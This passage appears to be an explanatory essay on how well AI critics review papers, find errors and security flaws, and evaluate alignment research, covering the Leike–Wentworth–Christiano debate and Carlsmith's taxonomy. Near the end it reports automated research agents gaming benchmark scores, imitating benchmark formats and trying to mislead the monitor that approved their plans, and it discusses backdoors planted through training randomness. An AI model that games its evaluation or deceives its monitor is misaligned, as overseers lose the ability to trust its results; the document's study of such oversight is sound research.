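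The AI reviewers also resembled one another more than the human reviewers did. In the pairs that Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared, two AI models made the same criticism about 21% of the time, against 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered the parts of a paper that 83% of the human criticisms addressed, but made the same point as only 46% of those criticisms. An editor who replaced three people with three models would therefore lose about half of the human criticisms. However, no person had made 26% of the AI criticisms.

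### Errors in published work

Several teams have used AI critics to check papers that had already passed peer review. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built from GPT-5 and run on 2,500 published AI papers. One instance of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a figure that contradicted the text, and another removed false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true number was about 300,000.

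People checked 316 reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The checker also found 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in their own papers, which measures its recall. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.7 reported × 0.83 precision / 0.6 recall). Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, though people judged about a third to be potentially important.

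Other tests don't measure precision. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, so models can complement one another even though their findings overlap more than people's do. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a statement that the paper reported all its measures, and no system flagged the omission. A critic can check a false statement against the rest of the paper, but it can notice an omission only if it knows what the paper should include.

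GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on these ten papers, about 51 per paper. Litvak doesn't know how many were correct, because the original papers had faults of their own. An editor would have to read all 51 comments on a paper to find the seven or so that identify planted errors.

The highest reported recall comes from clinical research. A Russian news report, *Large language models outdid people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies* (Gomenyuk, 2026; title translated), describes a test of 15 models on papers with known errors. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, while human reviewers had found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. The two AI judges that marked the reviews came from the same company, but they used a fixed answer key and did not know which model had written each review. The papers contained only 14 types of error, so a score of 99% does not show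 that the model would find nearly every error in an ordinary paper.

A widely shared project from November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 659 astrophysics papers in detail and announced 872 "major errors", but nobody had first checked how many of them were real. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that an astrophysicist looked at a few of these claims and quickly found mistakes in the AI's analysis. In one case, the AI disputed a paper's conclusion that its simulations matched observations. The astrophysicist thought the conclusion was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that the AI's "correction" relied on a measurement method that specialists generally avoid.

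A smaller effort in mathematics went better. For *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen papers in his research areas. It reported mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof he had published with colleagues in 2023 and had long doubted. A mathematician can usually settle whether a step in a proof is valid, while the dispute in astrophysics was partly about how strongly to word a conclusion. Castillo-Ramirez also read every report before publishing anything. The AI may have missed mistakes in the other papers, and five reports are too few for a reliable estimate of precision.

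### Security flaws

Some criticisms can be tested without an expert's opinion. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, one AI reviewer wrote that a program for simulating molecules might fail if its training examples became too similar. It reported that when it ran the relevant calculation on an extreme case, the calculation stopped with an error.

Programmers can confirm many security flaws in the same way, by running the program in a safe environment. This makes an unreliable critic more useful. A comment with a 10% chance of being right is a poor use of a programmer's time, but if a computer can test such comments and discard the false ones, the programmer sees only real flaws.

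After a test confirms a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix that closes the hole without breaking anything else, and the formula for the value of a comment has no separate term for this work. In 2026, reports of security flaws came in faster than fixes. When a maintainer has more confirmed flaws than time to fix them, another correct report helps only if it is more urgent than those already waiting or comes with a repair that is easy to check.

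## Can AI critics judge AI safety research and the design of new AI systems?

Running a program can often show whether it has a security flaw, but much AI safety research has no equivalent test. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) observes that many AI companies still plan to hand this research to AI. AI systems would propose training methods, safety techniques or designs for their own successors. People would decide which proposals are sound, with AI critics helping them find flaws. A mistake could do serious harm, because a company might train its next model with a flawed method and then rely on that model for further research.

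### Leike's case for the plan

Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people only have to build a "minimal viable product" for *alignment*, which means making AI systems do what people intend. This product would be an AI system good enough at alignment research to make more progress than people can, so people wouldn't have to solve the whole problem themselves. The system would do most of the research, and people would concentrate on evaluating its work. The system wouldn't have to report every flaw it knew about, as long as people had other ways to find flaws and threw out any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

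The plan depends on research being easier to evaluate than to produce. Some of Leike's evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had separate committees judge the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right. Leike says only that evaluating seems easier than producing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

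He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human researcher who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every company would have to find the solution for itself.

Leike expects people to evaluate research even better with AI help, and he is more optimistic because Saunders and colleagues' critic helped people find more flaws in summaries. But he names two situations in which evaluation could be much harder. One is work designed to fool the evaluator. Someone can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that can be triggered later) in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would miss the flaw in the training code. The other is code that might be too dangerous to run before review. Rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

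### A client who can't judge the work

Wentworth takes the opposite view in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can do this, but the client can't make use of this accurate critique and concludes that the task is possible in principle.

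Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle to handing alignment research to AI. In his example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, even though it was never a forecast of whether people would be happy. A critic that looked only for deception would have approved the answer too.

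A more expert critic may not solve the problem, because somebody has to choose or train that critic. Wentworth points out that it takes some expertise to tell a real expert from a confident impostor, and the same presumably applies to critics. Trial and error doesn't help someone who never notices that anything has gone wrong. He advises people who hope to hand over alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge would help.

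A reader who reviewed the essay objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can get some value from an expert. Developers could also train an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible. But the reviewer says they would have to train the explanations on questions they can check, and couldn't test whether the explanations remained reliable on questions they can't.

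### Training on the judge's mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related argument about training. He imagines that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy wants an AI that would tell it if its belief in human-level AI by about 2050 was unfounded. In his hypothetical, whenever the foundation holds an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who says the risk from AI is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on these judges' approval would learn to write reassuring essays. Yudkowsky says his own institute would have the same problem, because an AI trained on its approval would learn to exploit the flaws in its judgement.

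A critic trained by the same judges would have the same fault, since the judges would reward the objections they already found convincing. Training is also harder when experts disagree. If half of them consider an argument sound and the other half confused, a critic's reward depends on who happens to rate its critique.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* summarises this worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and proposes a way around it. Developers would reward an AI for investigating well rather than for reaching the right conclusion. For example, they would reward it for identifying important uncertainties and changing its mind when the evidence changes. They would use questions the graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Later they could ask several such AIs to research a question that matters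 to them, such as whether to release a model, and combine the answers.

Developers could partly test this by withholding post-2020 text from the training data, then checking whether the AI predicts later events or rediscovers later results. The proposal assumes that the AI is broadly trying to do its job. An AI that mainly wanted approval could investigate carefully only when it expected somebody to check. One commenter doubts that developers could keep it from recognizing those cases without withholding so much knowledge that it became much less useful for research.

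### How good the judge has to be

Wentworth and Christiano again took opposite sides in a long online discussion of Leike's proposal for a minimal viable product. Wentworth argued that selecting research because it looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. Christiano replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, good work is much easier to recognise than to produce. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle of the range between fields, with large differences between its branches.

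Another commenter used invented numbers to show why looking convincing might not be enough. Among all possible documents of a certain length, suppose that 2¹⁰⁰ contain a correct solution to alignment, while many more merely look correct to an expert. The longer the expert has to think, the fewer wrong ones get through:

| Time spent on each proposal | Proposals that look correct | Chance that a random one of these is correct |
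|---|---|---|
| A brief rating during training | 2³⁰⁰ | 1 in 2²⁰⁰ |
| A day | 2²⁵⁰ | 1 in 2¹⁵⁰ |
| A month | 2²⁰⁰ | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion |

Even if the expert thought about each proposal for five years, nearly every proposal they accepted would be wrong. But this assumes that documents are picked at random, and no researcher, human or AI, picks them that way. Christiano objected that the argument would apply equally to proposals by people, and that its conclusion would be the same however skilled the evaluator is. Wentworth replied that people can observe their own reasoning, which gives them evidence about a proposal beyond how convincing it looks. They agreed on where they differ. Christiano thinks that delegating becomes easier as evaluation improves, while Wentworth thinks that evaluation has little advantage over generation until evaluation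 is nearly perfect.

The table is more useful as a warning about training than as an estimate. If an AI is rewarded only for convincing an expert, something else has to steer it towards true proposals. A critic could help by exposing false proposals that look correct, but only if it can find their flaws and the expert can recognise them.

In the discussion, Leike distinguished two claims. The stronger one is that people can tell good proposals from bad, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was probably false. He was optimistic about the weaker claim that, with AI help, people are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

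He added that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because an AI can always produce more. Suppose that 1% of proposals are sound, and a reviewer recognises only a tenth of those but never accepts a bad one. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer accepts one, which is sound. If the reviewer also accepts 1% of the bad proposals, it accepts about ten bad ones along with the sound one.

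Commenters also returned to Leike's argument that a human researcher would have to convince others too. One replied that the mistakes in people's proposals are honest, whereas training may select for AI proposals whose mistakes are hidden. Leike accepted this as a fair point. Another thought people are too easily convinced, and gave the example of cryptography, where researchers have spent far more effort learning how ciphers fail than designing AES, a widely used cipher, and still can't prove that AES is secure. Christiano answered that an attack on a cipher is easier to recognise than to find. Both can be right, because recognising an attack is much easier than showing that none exists.

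### Three ways of evaluating research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Carlsmith's name for it | How people evaluate it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement has improved | Making a model cheat less often |
| "Normal science" | Use experiments or mathematics | Testing whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
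| "Conceptual research" | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety plan covers every serious danger |

He puts mathematics in the second group because people can check it reliably. A formal proof can still leave a conceptual question open, since somebody has to decide whether its definitions of "safe" or "honest" capture what people care about.

Whether work belongs in the third group depends on the evidence available when people have to judge it, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because it made testable predictions. The 2018 proposals for debate and recursive reward modelling were conceptual when they appeared, but researchers have since been able to test parts of them.

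This division explains much of the disagreement. Many NeurIPS papers report experiments or measurements, so their reviewers can judge more than the argument. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast that nobody could check for decades, and Wentworth's is about what a model's answer means. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research in the first two groups and worries most about the third, where people have been much less successful at reaching agreement. He also thinks AI could do a great deal of experimental research on oversight, which might make conceptual work easier to evaluate.

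People also judge work partly by who produced it, which could be less reliable when the producer is an AI. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's detailed and consistent alibi partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one so good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a critic that catches accidental programming mistakes might miss ones that an AI hid on purpose.

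### Automated researchers with a score to improve

The best evidence so far is about safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to correct bad behaviour in small open models. The agents worked on ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

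For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and returned the score. For each benchmark, this program calculated

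share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model behaves honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which drops sharply when a method makes little progress on one of them. With shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is 0.17. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

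The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved on the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues then used scores on this benchmark to choose which leading methods to test with Petri, an auditing tool that generates new scenarios and runs conversations with the model. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for just one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

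The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that the researchers addressed, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

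In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This resembles the plan of having an AI help build its successor. Sonnet 5's best dataset closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, while the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The early version had already received some training of this kind, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

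### What the critics did in the experiment

The agents used benchmark scores to find out which methods worked, so they did not need a critic for that. Some of those scores depended on an AI judge, but it graded answers that a trained model had already given. No critic had to decide from a written proposal whether a method would make a model safer.

The AI critics had the narrower job of enforcing the rules. One read each method's code and rejected the method if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's paper and rejected the method if the paper misdescribed it or left out an important detail. Both critics could check the code against something definite, either the rules or the paper, much as a critic in mathematics can check an answer against a reference solution.

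After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). One agent planned to put a banned imitation of a benchmark into its data and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

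The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, not any that it missed. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 served as both agent and monitor, so an agent that was trying might know what its monitor would overlook.

People had also done the conceptual work in advance by choosing the ten failures and deciding which benchmarks measured them. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they are easy to measure, and acknowledge that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, or to new and rare failures that have no benchmark yet.

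### Judging a proposal before anyone tests it

Critics would matter more if experiments were slower. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers couldn't try 150 methods on failures like that. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can test the most promising ones first. The critic in *Verify Less, Evolve More* made similar predictions about machine-learning ideas, but still misjudged a third of them after training. A critic with that error rate could save time by ranking methods, but it is far too unreliable to replace testing them.

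Judging a proposal by qualities such as novelty can also mislead. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning methods were rated more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. But in the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Conceptual arguments are harder to use as tests because researchers often have no trusted answer to check a critique against. The AI reviewer at AAAI-26 was much worse at finding exaggerated claims about a paper's significance than at finding errors of correctness, which gives some indication of the difficulty. Judging significance is closer to what conceptual research requires, but a false claim in a finished paper is easier to identify than a wrong assumption shared by a whole field.

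Carlsmith suggests several ways to test critics on such work. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who overlook the mistakes can find them with an AI's help. They could also ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends, or withhold recent string theory results and see whether physicists from other fields can recover them with the AI's help. All of these tests need somebody who already knows the answer, so a critic could pass them and still miss a mistake that no expert has noticed.
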